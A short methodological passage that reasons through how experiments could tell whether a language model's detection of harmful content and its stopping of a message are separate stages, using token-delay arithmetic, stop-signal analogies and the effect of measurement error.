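If the model took 33 tokens with both changes, the 6-token interaction would show that the delays don't simply add up, but two separate steps could still produce it. With clear wording, the model is ready to stop 17 tokens after the reveal and waits 4 more for its clause to end, at token 21. With vague wording, it isn't ready until token 23. By then it has begun another clause, so it waits 10 tokens, until token 33. Detection still comes before execution, but the delay in detection has changed how long execution takes.

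Two stopping mechanisms could also produce an interaction if either one can stop the message alone. If each takes 17 tokens, slowing one by 10 tokens doesn't delay the stop, but slowing both by 10 delays it by 10. Explaining an interaction therefore requires further experiments.

A result of 27 tokens would support separate stages, but a single process could also produce it. For example, a process with 17 steps, at one token each, would take 27 tokens if vague wording added 6 steps and the clause rule added 4. The case for separate stages would be stronger if the harm reading also rose 6 tokens later with vague wording but did not move when researchers added the clause rule.

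As with SSRTs, they would also need precise estimates. If each of the four stopping times had a standard error of 2 tokens, the experiment could easily fail to distinguish 27 tokens from 33.
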